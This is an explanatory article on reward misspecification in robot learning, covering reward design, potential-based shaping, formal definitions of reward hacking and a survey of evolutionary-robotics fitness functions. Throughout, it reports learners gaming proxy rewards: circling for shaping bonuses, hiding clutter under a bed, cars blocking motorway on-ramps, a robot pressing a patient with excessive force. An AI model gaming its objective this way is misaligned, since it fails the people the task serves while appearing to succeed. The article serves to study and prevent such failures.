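# Reward misspecification in robot learning: why hand-designed fitness functions become unreliable for complex or unstructured tasks

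## How robots learn from a score, and why the score can be wrong

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the score that a learning robot maximizes and the result that its designers want. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a score that a computer can calculate, but for many useful tasks nobody knows how to write that calculation down. Engineers therefore use something they can compute, such as the distance between a gripper and a cup, and hope that a robot that scores well also does the job. This often works on a clean table with one cup. In a cluttered bedroom, or with a patient in the bed, the robot may learn to score very well without doing the job.

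### Two ways of learning from a score

Reinforcement learning scores a robot at every step. At each moment the robot is in some *state*: its joint angles and speeds, and the positions of the things around it. It takes an *action*, for instance a set of motor commands. The world moves to a new state, and a formula called the *reward function* produces a number, the *reward*. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, or controller, usually a neural network. The learning algorithm looks for a policy with a high *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over time:

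$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 and 0.6% at γ = 0.95. The algorithm tries actions, estimates which led to higher returns, and shifts the policy towards those.

Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process. Most of it describes the robot and its surroundings, which are the same whether the arm has to stack blocks or throw them. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on having language models write reward functions, calls the reward the only task-specific signal in the objective and concludes that it entirely determines the learned behaviour. That slightly overstates the reward's role, because a learner can also fail to find the behaviour that scores best, but it explains why so much depends on the reward formula.

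Evolutionary robotics scores whole trials instead. The 2015 review *Evolutionary robotics* describes a program that starts with a population of random controllers, each written as a string of code. The program installs each controller in a real or simulated robot, lets the robot run, and computes a single number, the *fitness*, from what happened. It then picks parents according to fitness, copies their code with random changes, and tests the offspring the same way, repeating the cycle until it runs out of trials or some controller is good enough. In the review's example, a small robot moves through a maze, and its fitness depends on how far from the exit it ends up.

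The reinforcement learning and evolutionary loops use different terms for similar things. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the return of a run in reinforcement learning is roughly equivalent to fitness in evolutionary methods, and to cost with the sign reversed in control engineering. Both loops look for the policy with the best average score over many runs, though an evolutionary program may use the mean of only a few trials. One difference that matters for design is that a return has to be a sum of per-step rewards, while a fitness function may take any form. This freedom has allowed evolutionary roboticists to classify fitness functions by how much knowledge of the solution they contain. A badly chosen score does the same kind of damage in either loop.

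### The reward and what the designer cares about

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness by which somebody outside judges the result. They then asked which reward function produces the most fitness. In the notation of later papers, this *reward design problem* is to find

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(A(R))\big]$$

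Here R is a candidate reward function, and A is the entire training procedure, which takes R and produces a policy. F scores that policy by what the designer cares about, and the expectation averages over luck. F applies to what the trained robot does, never to the reward it collected. (The word "fitness" does double duty in this literature. F is the task metric, the thing that matters, whereas the fitness function inside an evolutionary loop is a formula somebody wrote, and it can miss the task metric as badly as any reward.)

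*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward writing, gives the example of a robot that must lift a cube and hold it up for two seconds. The reward is the sum of terms for reaching, lifting and holding. F is the share of test runs in which the robot holds the cube up for the full two seconds, so eight successes in ten runs give F = 0.8.

The true objective, F, often gives a robot too little to learn from directly. *STRIDE* (2025), which studies humanoid robots, starts from a true objective that may be too hard to optimize directly. The designer can evaluate it only by testing a trained policy, so each evaluation requires a training run. Sometimes F has no formula. In *REvolve* (2024), it comes from people who evaluate the trained policies.

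Even an F that is trivial to compute can make a poor reward. Singh and colleagues simulated an agent on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of time steps it spent not hungry. Drinking did not itself add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The obvious reward, which was positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best one also penalized thirst slightly, giving a hungry agent −0.05 if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Every function that beat the best reward that ignored thirst included an extra penalty for it, and the useful range was narrow, with a peak at 0.04. Some other rewards made drinking too attractive, so the agent was free of thirst far more of the time but achieved little fitness.

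So a hint about how to succeed can help a learner with limited time, but the same hint can hurt it if given the wrong weight. Singh and colleagues found the right weight by exhaustive search in a tiny world where they could compute F exactly, but roboticists rarely have any of these advantages.

### What makes a task hard to score

Driving to a marked point on the floor is among the easiest robot tasks to score. The remaining distance captures most of the task, the robot's sensors can measure it, and how the robot gets there matters little.

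Tidying a room has no such number, because there is no agreed way to measure how far a messy room is from a tidy one. A room halfway through being tidied, with the cupboard emptied onto the bed, can look worse than it did at the start. Owners also differ in what they count as tidy.

Many tasks also require balancing many attributes. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to identify all such attributes, quantify each one and combine them into a single number, which means deciding how many minutes of delay are equivalent to a given risk of a crash. Passengers, regulators and pedestrians would make that trade-off differently. Leaving out an attribute, such as comfort, gives it a weight of zero. A car that learns from progress alone may accelerate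 and brake violently because doing so doesn't lower its score.

Camera images show fairly well whether a robot has pressed a button, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* points out that it is much harder to tell from them whether a robot has successfully bathed a bedridden person. Better sensors would not solve another problem the study raises: a task description usually covers what to achieve but leaves most of the *how* unstated. In one of the study's simulations, a robot scratched a patient's itch and earned at least 75% of the benchmark's built-in reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of a 300 kg load. Anyone asked beforehand would have ruled out such force, but the task description had not mentioned it.

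### A lamp behind a wall

A score can be bad even when the task has an obvious distance to measure. Suppose a robot must reach a lamp 2 m away. A long, thin wall stands midway between them, with one end joined to the side of the room. The shortest route around the open end is 7 m, with 3.5 m to the end of the wall and 3.5 m from there to the lamp. The designer scores each trial by the robot's straight-line distance from the lamp when the trial ends, and a lower score is better.

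| Where the trial ends | Distance walked | Straight-line distance to the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, without moving | 0 m | 2 m |
| Against the wall | 1 m | 1 m |
| At the open end of the wall | 3.5 m | 3.5 m |
| At the lamp | 7 m | 0 m |

A controller that drives straight into the wall halves the robot's distance to the goal. One that has learned to reach the end of the wall has solved half the problem, but it scores worse than a robot that never moved. It has to cover more than 6 m of the 7 m route before it outscores the robot at the wall, and an evolutionary program that breeds from the best scorers will probably have discarded it long before then.

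Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call an objective *deceptive* when it leads the search in the wrong direction, so that a reasonable algorithm following it is unlikely to reach the goal in reasonable time. Their example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when pulled, so escaping it requires first pushing the fingers further in. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to write an objective that rewards the steps leading to it.

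A designer with a floor plan can easily fix the lamp example by scoring the robot on the length of the route left to the lamp, which keeps falling as the robot follows that route. This works because the designer has already solved the problem by finding the route. For a task like tidying a room, no designer has an equivalent plan from which to calculate the score.

The other obvious fix is to ignore distance and give the robot 1 for touching the lamp and 0 for everything else. This is a *sparse* reward, whereas a *dense* reward gives feedback at most steps. A sparse reward never scores a robot higher for staying at the wall than for taking the route to the lamp, but it gives no guidance until a robot reaches the lamp. If one random controller in 100,000 reaches it, a first generation of 200 has about a 0.2% chance of containing a success. Otherwise all 200 score zero and the program picks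 parents at random. A reinforcement learner likewise gets a return of zero for every attempt that misses the lamp. Evolutionary roboticists call this the *bootstrap problem*. *Overcoming the bootstrap problem in evolutionary robotics using behavioral diversity* (2009) describes it as a first random population whose members all perform equally poorly, which leaves selection with no gradient to follow.

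Designers therefore have to balance how easy a score is to learn from against how faithfully it reflects the task. Most compromise with *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards to the true reward to speed up learning. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but a bonus that merely looks sensible may change it.

### Proxies, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

A *proxy reward* is a computable reward used in place of the task metric. It is *misspecified* when it differs from the task metric in a way that can give worse behaviour a higher score. *Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while failing the task. Knox and colleagues describe a common form, in which an agent rewarded for progress moves in circles, collecting the same reward on every lap and never reaching the goal. They dislike the usual names for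 this behaviour because they imply that the agent is at fault, when it has correctly optimized a flawed formula. Their complaint is fair, since the agent has no access to what the designer meant.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a robot is learning to tidy a room. Among ordinary attempts, which aren't optimized to lower the number of objects left on the floor, that number tracks tidiness well. But a learning algorithm searches far beyond ordinary attempts and keeps whatever lowers the count, including sweeping everything under the bed.

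Some trade-offs within a reward are legitimate. Knox and colleagues compare a fuel cost, which drivers do care about, with a bonus for a habit that usually accompanies good driving. If the weights are right, a car that burns more fuel to avoid a crash correctly earns a higher total score. But if the car gives up safety to collect more of the habit bonus, its score rises even though it is driving worse.

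### A wrong reward or a poor learner

When a robot misbehaves, the reward may be wrong, or the algorithm may have failed to maximize a sound reward. The two failures can look the same to an observer. To tell them apart, Knox and colleagues propose comparing the return of the run that went wrong with the return of the same run changed just enough to remove the bad behaviour. If the original run has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole.

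Discounting can change which run scores higher, as the robot stuck at the wall shows. Suppose its reward at each step is the number of metres it moved closer to the lamp, with movement away counted as negative. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the total reduction in distance, which is 1 for the robot at the wall and 2 for the one at the lamp. The reward ranks the two correctly, so the robot at the wall is stuck only because the learner has not found the better run. If the robot moves 10 cm per step and γ is 0.95, driving into the wall returns about 0.80, because the gain comes at once. Going around the wall to the lamp returns about −0.15, because the negative rewards from the detour come early and the gain comes late. With the same reward formula, driving into the wall now scores higher, and further training would only make the robot more reliable at it. Knox and colleagues note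 that the undiscounted sum is generally considered the correct measure for tasks that end, but nearly all the driving papers they examined discount anyway, to help the algorithms learn.

Opinions differ on the undiscounted case. The reward passes the test of Knox and colleagues because the lamp scores higher than the wall, so by that test the remedy is a better learner or a better starting policy. Lehman and Stanley would still blame the objective, because a score that rises towards a dead end will mislead almost any method that tries to increase it. Both descriptions are accurate, because ranking finished behaviours correctly and guiding an untrained robot towards the best of them are separate requirements. A designer who checks only the ranking can still end up with a robot that never leaves the wall.

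## What theory proves about proxy rewards

### A bonus for approaching the goal

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and then steer it to a distant goal. They added a shaping reward for riding towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away. The rider learned to ride in circles, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

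Suppose a robot starts 10 m from its goal. It earns 1 for every metre of approach, nothing for retreat, and 20 on arrival, which ends the trial. Driving straight there earns 10 + 20 = 30. Driving 5 m forward and 5 m back seven times earns 35 and returns the robot to the start, where it can repeat the cycle. Without discounting, a bigger arrival bonus doesn't fix this, because the robot can shuttle first and collect the bonus at the end. If a trial allows 100 m of driving, the most the robot can earn is 75, by making nine of these round trips before driving to the goal.

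### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 which bonuses are safe to add. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sets out their theorem. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which assigns a number to every state, much as a map assigns a height to every place. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

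Adding F to a reward function leaves its set of optimal policies unchanged. Over a run of T steps the discounted bonuses form a telescoping sum, in which every potential between the first and the last cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the run never ends, discounting shrinks the first term to zero. If it ends at the goal, the first term is zero because the designer sets the potential there to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

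A natural potential for the robot 10 m from its goal is the negative of the remaining distance in metres. Without discounting, F is then +1 for each metre the robot moves toward the goal and −1 for each metre it moves away. Driving straight to the goal still earns a total reward of 30, but the seven trips forward and back now earn 0.

With discounting, the safe bonus can be positive even when the robot stands still. If γ is 0.99, a robot that stays 10 m from the goal receives a bonus of 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1 at every step. Over an endless run, these discounted bonuses add up to 10, the same total as for every other run from that starting point.

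| Behaviour | Arrival reward only | Plus 1 per metre of approach | Plus the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 18.3 | 27.8 | 28.3 |
| 5 m forward and back, forever | 0 | 51.3 | 10.0 |
| Standing still forever | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

If a trial ends at a time limit, the term with Φ(s_T) remains, so the robot's total reward depends partly on its state at that moment. The designer has to set the potential to zero at those endings too.

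Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy for the worse under some combination of robot dynamics and underlying reward. A designer who knows the particular task may still be able to use such a bonus safely. At γ = 0.95, for example, the plain approach bonus does no harm here, because later trips are discounted so heavily that shuttling forever earns 11.3, while driving straight earns 20.6.

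Without discounting, bonuses are safe for every task only if they come from a potential. If the bonuses around a loop add up to more than zero, a robot can circle to collect them. If they add up to less than zero, they may deter a patrol robot whose job is to go round that loop. Safe bonuses must therefore add up to zero around every loop. The total bonus between two places is then the same by any route, and those totals define a potential.

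The theorem guarantees that a potential-based bonus preserves the best policy for the underlying reward, even when that reward is a bad one. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) repeats a textbook example in which a robot rewarded for collecting rubbish may create more rubbish to collect. Adding a potential-based bonus would preserve the incentive to create rubbish.

The example of the lamp behind the wall has a related problem. The robot's reward at each step was the number of metres it moved closer to the lamp, with nothing extra for touching it. If the distance after each step is multiplied by γ, this reward becomes a pure potential-based bonus. Every endless run then has a discounted return of exactly 2, whether the robot stays at the wall or never moves, and so does the run that ends at the lamp. The shaping no longer favours the wall, but no underlying reward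 favours the lamp either. Adding a reward of 1 for touching the lamp makes the successful run worth only 0.03 more at γ = 0.95, because that reward is discounted over the 70 steps the robot takes to get there.

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how fast a robot finds it. Roy cites a result by Wiewiora and colleagues (2003) that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the learner the potential as its first estimate of future reward. A good estimate saves a lot of exploration, but the ideal one is the true long-run value of every state, which a designer knows only after solving the task. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but were much less sensitive to badly chosen weights. This is useful because designers usually tune the weights by hand. Audits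 of published driving rewards show that many designers still use shaping that lacks the theorem's guarantee.

### Hackable proxies

Safe shaping does not help a designer whose underlying reward is itself a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a policy can improve on a proxy and get worse on the *true reward*, which is the task metric written as a reward function. They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

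$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and no step that raises the proxy can lower the true reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values rooms A, B and C at 3, 2 and 2, while the proxy counts only A. If the robot switches from cleaning B and C to cleaning A, the proxy rises from 0 to 3 but the true value falls from 4 to 3, so the proxy is hackable. If the battery lasts for only one room a day, the same proxy is unhackable because A is the most valuable room.

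A cruder proxy can be safer. Counting clean rooms ignores differences in their value, but any two rooms are worth more than any one, so a higher count never means a lower true value. This no longer holds if room A is worth 5, because A alone is then worth more than B and C together. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a designer can leave out details as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single detail included.

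These safe cases no longer exist once the robot may act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is *trivial* (it gives every policy the same return) or the two are *equivalent* (they rank all policies identically). Potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive constant produce equivalent rewards, but a proxy that simplifies the true reward is not equivalent to it.

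The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If a robot chooses between two policies at random, its expected return is therefore the average of their returns, weighted by the probability of choosing each. In the room-counting example, where the rooms' true values are again 3, 2 and 2, cleaning only room A earns one third of the proxy reward for cleaning everything and three sevenths, or 43%, of the true reward. A second robot that cleans everything on 40% of days and nothing on the others averages 1.2 rooms and a true value of 2.8, compared with 1 room and a true value of 3 for the robot that always cleans A. The second robot scores higher by the proxy but lower by the true reward, and the same happens for any probability between 33% and 43%. Ruling out all such reversals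 requires the two fractions to be equal for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

That argument covers a robot that tosses the coin once and sticks with the outcome. Many learned policies instead randomize at every step. In a corridor, a robot that chooses left or right again at each step mostly moves back and forth, instead of heading to one end as it would if it chose once. Skalse and colleagues reached the same conclusion for these policies, using a more involved geometric argument. The conclusion also holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only those that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

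If a set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, some proxy exists that is unhackable and neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. A designer choosing among 20 fixed controllers can therefore hope for a safe simplification of the true reward, but one training a neural network with adjustable action probabilities can't rely on this result.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards for narrow tasks are hackable. A reward for washing dishes, for example, is a proxy for everything the household wants, including unbroken plates and a dry floor, so the theorem applies to it. They suggest using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment. That advice seems just as sound for hand-written rewards.

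### Tasks that no per-step reward expresses

Because returns are weighted sums of rewards, some goals have no correct reward function. Skalse and colleagues analysed a tiny environment that can be pictured as two rooms. The robot starts in either room with equal probability and chooses at each step which room to be in next. The discount factor γ is 0.5. The robot has four deterministic policies: always go to the first room, always go to the second, stay put, or swap rooms at every step. There are 24 ways to rank these policies from best to worst, and reward functions can produce only 12 of them.

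Counting how often each policy takes each action shows why. Whatever the reward function, the returns satisfy

$$\tfrac12\big[J(\text{first}) + J(\text{second})\big] = \tfrac34\,J(\text{stay}) + \tfrac14\,J(\text{swap})$$

No reward can rank both "always go to the first room" and "always go to the second room" above both of the other policies. An owner might want the robot to adopt one room as its base wherever it starts, without minding which room, but no reward that scores rooms and moves can express this clear goal.

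These formulas are *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel and colleagues, 2021) shows that such rewards cannot specify every ordering of policies or of trajectories, a limit that Skalse and colleagues cite alongside their own. Adding memory to the state often overcomes this limit. In the two-room case, a score of 1 for every run with exactly one change of room would work, because both wanted policies would average 0.5 and the other two would get 0. But computing this reward requires the number of moves so far, so the designer must add a counter to the state, whereas a fitness function can count the moves at the end of the run.

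For a physical robot, this limit is perhaps less worrying than hackability. "Water each plant once" requires a record of which plants the robot has watered, and a programmer can add one. But the designer has to notice that the record is missing, and the robot needs sensors good enough to keep it up to date.

### Proxies judged against a reference policy

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair among infinitely many policies, even if no learner would ever find either one. The definition also counts harmless mismatches. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would greatly increase the true reward without changing the proxy, but nobody expects a robot to discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. A real learner starts from one policy, changes it step by step and tries only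 a tiny fraction of the possible policies.

This reply is fair, but it assumes the learner will stay as limited as it is today. A proxy that is safe with a weak optimizer may become unsafe as the optimizer improves. Skalse and colleagues point to the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, on which better-tuned training produced a cartwheel that scored far above all earlier results and broke the simulator.

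Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition of reward hacking that is closer to how designers work. They argue that designers have ordinary behaviour in mind and write a reward that tracks the goal within that range. In their traffic example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive roughly as they do now. When they trained automated cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left drivers stuck on the ramps, unable to get to work.

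A *correlated proxy* is a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a chosen *reference policy* visits. The proxy can still be very wrong in situations the reference policy never meets. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did, so mediocre performance alone does not count.

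If the cleaning robot's reference policy tosses a fair coin for each room and the proxy again counts only A, the true value averages 3.5 and the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.73. A robot that always cleans A and nothing else gets the highest possible proxy score but a true value of 3, which is below the reference policy's average, so the proxy is hackable. If the reference policy instead cleans one random room each day, its true value averages 2.33. Every policy that always cleans A has a true value of at least 3, so the same proxy is no longer hackable.

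Laidlaw and colleagues used the definition to prove a lower bound on how much a new policy π improves on the reference policy π₀:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

R is the true reward, R̃ is the proxy, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy. χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. It is zero if the policies are identical and grows steeply if the new policy often does things that the reference policy rarely does.

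Two robots start from the coin-tossing reference policy and change it so that they clean A every day. The first never cleans B or C, while the second still tosses coins for them. Both have a proxy score of 3, so the proxy alone doesn't distinguish them. For the first robot, χ² is 7 and the bound allows a loss of up to 2.3; the actual loss is 0.5. For the second, χ² is 1 and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.9; the actual gain is 1.5. Cleaning A more often without changing anything else is therefore provably safe here. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train policies against every reward that fits the correlation. They also proved a tighter bound, which guarantees the second robot's full gain of 1.5.

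The comparison has to cover the states a policy reaches as well as its actions. A delivery robot that turns one degree further left than the reference policy after every metre takes nearly the same actions, yet after 90 m it faces at right angles to the intended route. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost none of the penalties based only on differences in actions can give a general guarantee of this kind.

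The guarantee is useful for robots that already perform the task tolerably well. It isn't useful for a policy that enters states the reference policy never visits, because the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad, as Liu and colleagues point out. A robot learning to walk has to enter such states, because its early policies only make it fall over. Applying the guarantee also requires a value for r, so the designer needs some measurements of the true reward.

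For a new skill, the definition can even miss obvious failures. In the bicycle example, if the reference policy is an untrained rider and the true reward is given only for arriving, that rider and the one who circles forever both earn zero. The circling rider does no worse than the reference, so by this definition it is not reward hacking.

Other researchers have nevertheless adopted this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition, and proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable under this looser definition. The best policy for a repaired reward therefore does at least as well as the reference policy, a guarantee that is more useful when the reference policy is good.

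### How the damage grows

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes how the true reward changes as a system optimizes a proxy harder. It considers a family of output distributions in which a single number sets the strength of optimization. Under broad conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, optimizing past the peak only does harm. If this result applied to robot training, a designer could stop at the first lasting drop in task performance. But training a robot changes thousands or millions of network weights at once, and the theorem does not establish that this produces a family of the required kind. Finding the peak also requires measuring the true reward during training.

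A proxy can harm training even when it gives the right behaviour the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient methods, which make a policy's better-scoring outputs more likely. If a bad output's proxy reward is above the policy's current average but below the best output's, the policy may drift towards the bad output and stall near it. The robot stuck at the wall in the undiscounted lamp example is in much the same position. The proof concerns policies that produce a whole output at a time, so applying it to a robot means treating an entire run as one output.

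How badly a proxy reward can fail depends on what it leaves out. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about proxies that include only some of the attributes people care about. Optimizing such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low if each further improvement in an attribute is worth less than the last and requires giving up more of the other attributes. Both conditions are plausible for a household robot. The tenth minute spent polishing a table adds less than the first, and on a busy day it displaces something more important. However, the theorem describes the result of unlimited optimization, and a robot with a weak motor and a two-hour battery will stop far short of that.

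Most theory measures failure by the distance from the best possible policy, as error bounds for learned rewards do. That lumps together a robot that tidies slowly and one that wrecks the room. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two other yardsticks. *Baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and anything below it is harm. *Orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a home whose contents lie wherever chance put them. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

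$$V \le \eta\,V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)\,V^{\varnothing}$$

where V^⊥ is the orthogonal value and V^∅ the baseline. In their worked grid example the baseline is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of what people had built up. A robot that knocks over a vase falls just below the baseline, which is harmful but hardly a catastrophe. The definition gives researchers a scale for severity, but it does not predict where on that scale any particular robot will land.

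The theorems also don't give a failure rate. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting the policies that a proxy ranks in the wrong order, weighted by the chance that a learner encounters them. For a neural network controller, those chances depend on the algorithm, the starting weights and the simulator, and Skalse and colleagues describe the optimization in modern deep reinforcement learning as poorly understood. A theorem can show that a reward for tidying a room is hackable, but researchers would have to train robots on it to find out what fraction of them learn to sweep everything under the bed.

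## A survey of the fitness functions used in evolutionary robotics

Evolutionary roboticists have trained robots with hand-written fitness functions since the early 1990s. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) collects these functions, rewrites them in a common notation and sorts them by how much each one assumes about the solution. Its tables list 53 projects, all but one of which involved a physical robot, typically a wheeled machine 5 to 20 cm across in a small arena.

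Nelson and colleagues sorted fitness functions this way because they wanted the field to produce controllers for tasks that people don't understand well enough to program. If the fitness function already describes the solution, a successful robot has learned little that its designer didn't know, though this may not matter to an engineer who just needs a working robot.

### Seven classes

| Class | What raises the score | A robot task | Prior knowledge |
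|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reproducing recorded responses to recorded sensor readings | Copying a person who drives the robot by remote control | Very high |
| Behavioural | Acting in ways the designer expects to work | Following a wall by keeping the side sensors at set readings | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple skill at first, then harder ones as the formula changes | Approaching a triangle while avoiding a rectangle | Moderate to high |
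| Tailored | Full or partial completion, often combined with behavioural terms | Herding another robot into a goal area | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | The same result throughout, under harder and harder conditions | Carrying a peg out of an arena | Moderate |
| Competitive | Doing better than a rival robot | Chasing another robot, or escaping from it | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | The final result, however the robot achieved it | Walking as far as possible | Very low |

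For a robot that has to drive to a lamp, a behavioural function might reward facing the lamp, an aggregate function would reward only arriving, and a tailored function might reward both. Rewarding the robot for facing the lamp is unhelpful if a wall is in the way. Nelson and colleagues point out that even rewarding it for getting closer assumes that closer is better, an assumption that traps the robot behind the wall.

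Behavioural and tailored functions account for 34 of the 53 projects. Designers arrived at them by trial and error, relying on their own expertise.

### One function, term by term

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, wrote a behavioural function that several other projects in the survey adapted. Their robot, the Khepera, is a disc 55 mm across with a wheel on each side and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. It had to keep moving around a walled corridor without hitting anything. At each step it earned

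$$\Phi = V\,\big(1-\sqrt{\Delta v}\,\big)\,(1-i)$$

V is the average speed at which the wheels turn, in either direction. Δv is the difference between the two wheels' speeds, counting backward rotation as negative, and i is the reading of the most strongly activated sensor, which rises as a wall gets closer. All three run from 0 to 1, and a robot's fitness is the average of Φ over its trial. The formula gives these scores for some simple behaviours:

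| Behaviour | V | Δv | i | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still in the open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spinning in place at full speed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushing against a wall, wheels at full speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Driving straight at 60% speed, walls faintly detected | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Curving gently in the open, wheels at 100% and 80% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.62 |

The speed term rules out standing still, which would otherwise be the safest way to avoid walls. The straightness term rules out spinning, the easiest way to keep the wheels turning without hitting anything, and the sensor term rules out pushing against a wall. Because Floreano and Mondada multiplied the terms, a robot that scores zero on any one of them scores zero overall. If they had added the terms instead, a robot standing still in the open would have scored two out of a possible three.

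The formula also assumes that good navigation means driving fast, straight and well away from walls. A robot that followed one wall closely would also get around the corridor, but it would score badly. Because of the square root, a small difference between wheel speeds reduces the gently curving robot's score by 32%. Lund and Miglino (1996) squared the difference instead, which would reduce the same robot's score by 1%. Their robots also learned the task, so the exact penalty evidently didn't matter much for a task this easy.

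The formula does not measure travel, so a robot that moved back and forth along one straight stretch of corridor could score about as well as one that completed laps. Okura and colleagues (2003) guarded against a similar problem in their obstacle-avoidance function by dividing the score by the number of times the motors reversed.

In the first generations of the 1994 experiment, the best controllers moved the robot forward at about 2 mm/s, and most of the others made it spin in place. By the 50th generation, after about 33 hours of trials on the real robot, the best controllers drove smooth laps. They peaked at 48 mm/s in open stretches, although the motors could reach 80 mm/s. Floreano and Mondada explain that the robot updated its sensors and motors only every 300 milliseconds, so a faster robot would often have hit a wall before detecting it. The controllers evolved this speed limit even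 though the fitness function did not specify one and its speed term rewarded driving faster.

### A shorter formula and a battery

In 1994 Floreano and Mondada described the experimenter's role as rather small, but in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996) they argued that a robot evolved with the same tailored fitness function is hardly autonomous, because the experimenter dictates its behaviour. For a new experiment they deleted the straightness term, leaving V(1 − i), and gave the robot a simulated battery that ran flat after 50 steps. A black patch of floor under a light in one corner recharged the battery.

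A robot could run for at most 150 steps, and its fitness was its total score divided by 150. A robot that spun in the middle of the arena until its battery died could therefore score no more than 0.33. A robot that drove over the charging patch scored nothing while it was there, but recharging let it run longer and keep scoring. After 240 generations, which took ten days, the best robot crossed the arena in nearly straight lines and returned to the patch with about a tenth of its battery left, although the fitness function rewarded neither driving straight nor recharging.

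This is good evidence that a shorter formula can produce richer behaviour, but the designers had moved some of their knowledge from the formula into the robot and its surroundings. Floreano and Mondada chose the battery life, put a light over the charger, and gave the robot sensors for light, floor brightness and battery charge. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that designers also build knowledge into sensors and surroundings, but their scale measures only the knowledge in the fitness function, so they still class V(1 − i) as behavioural.

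### Too much guidance or too little

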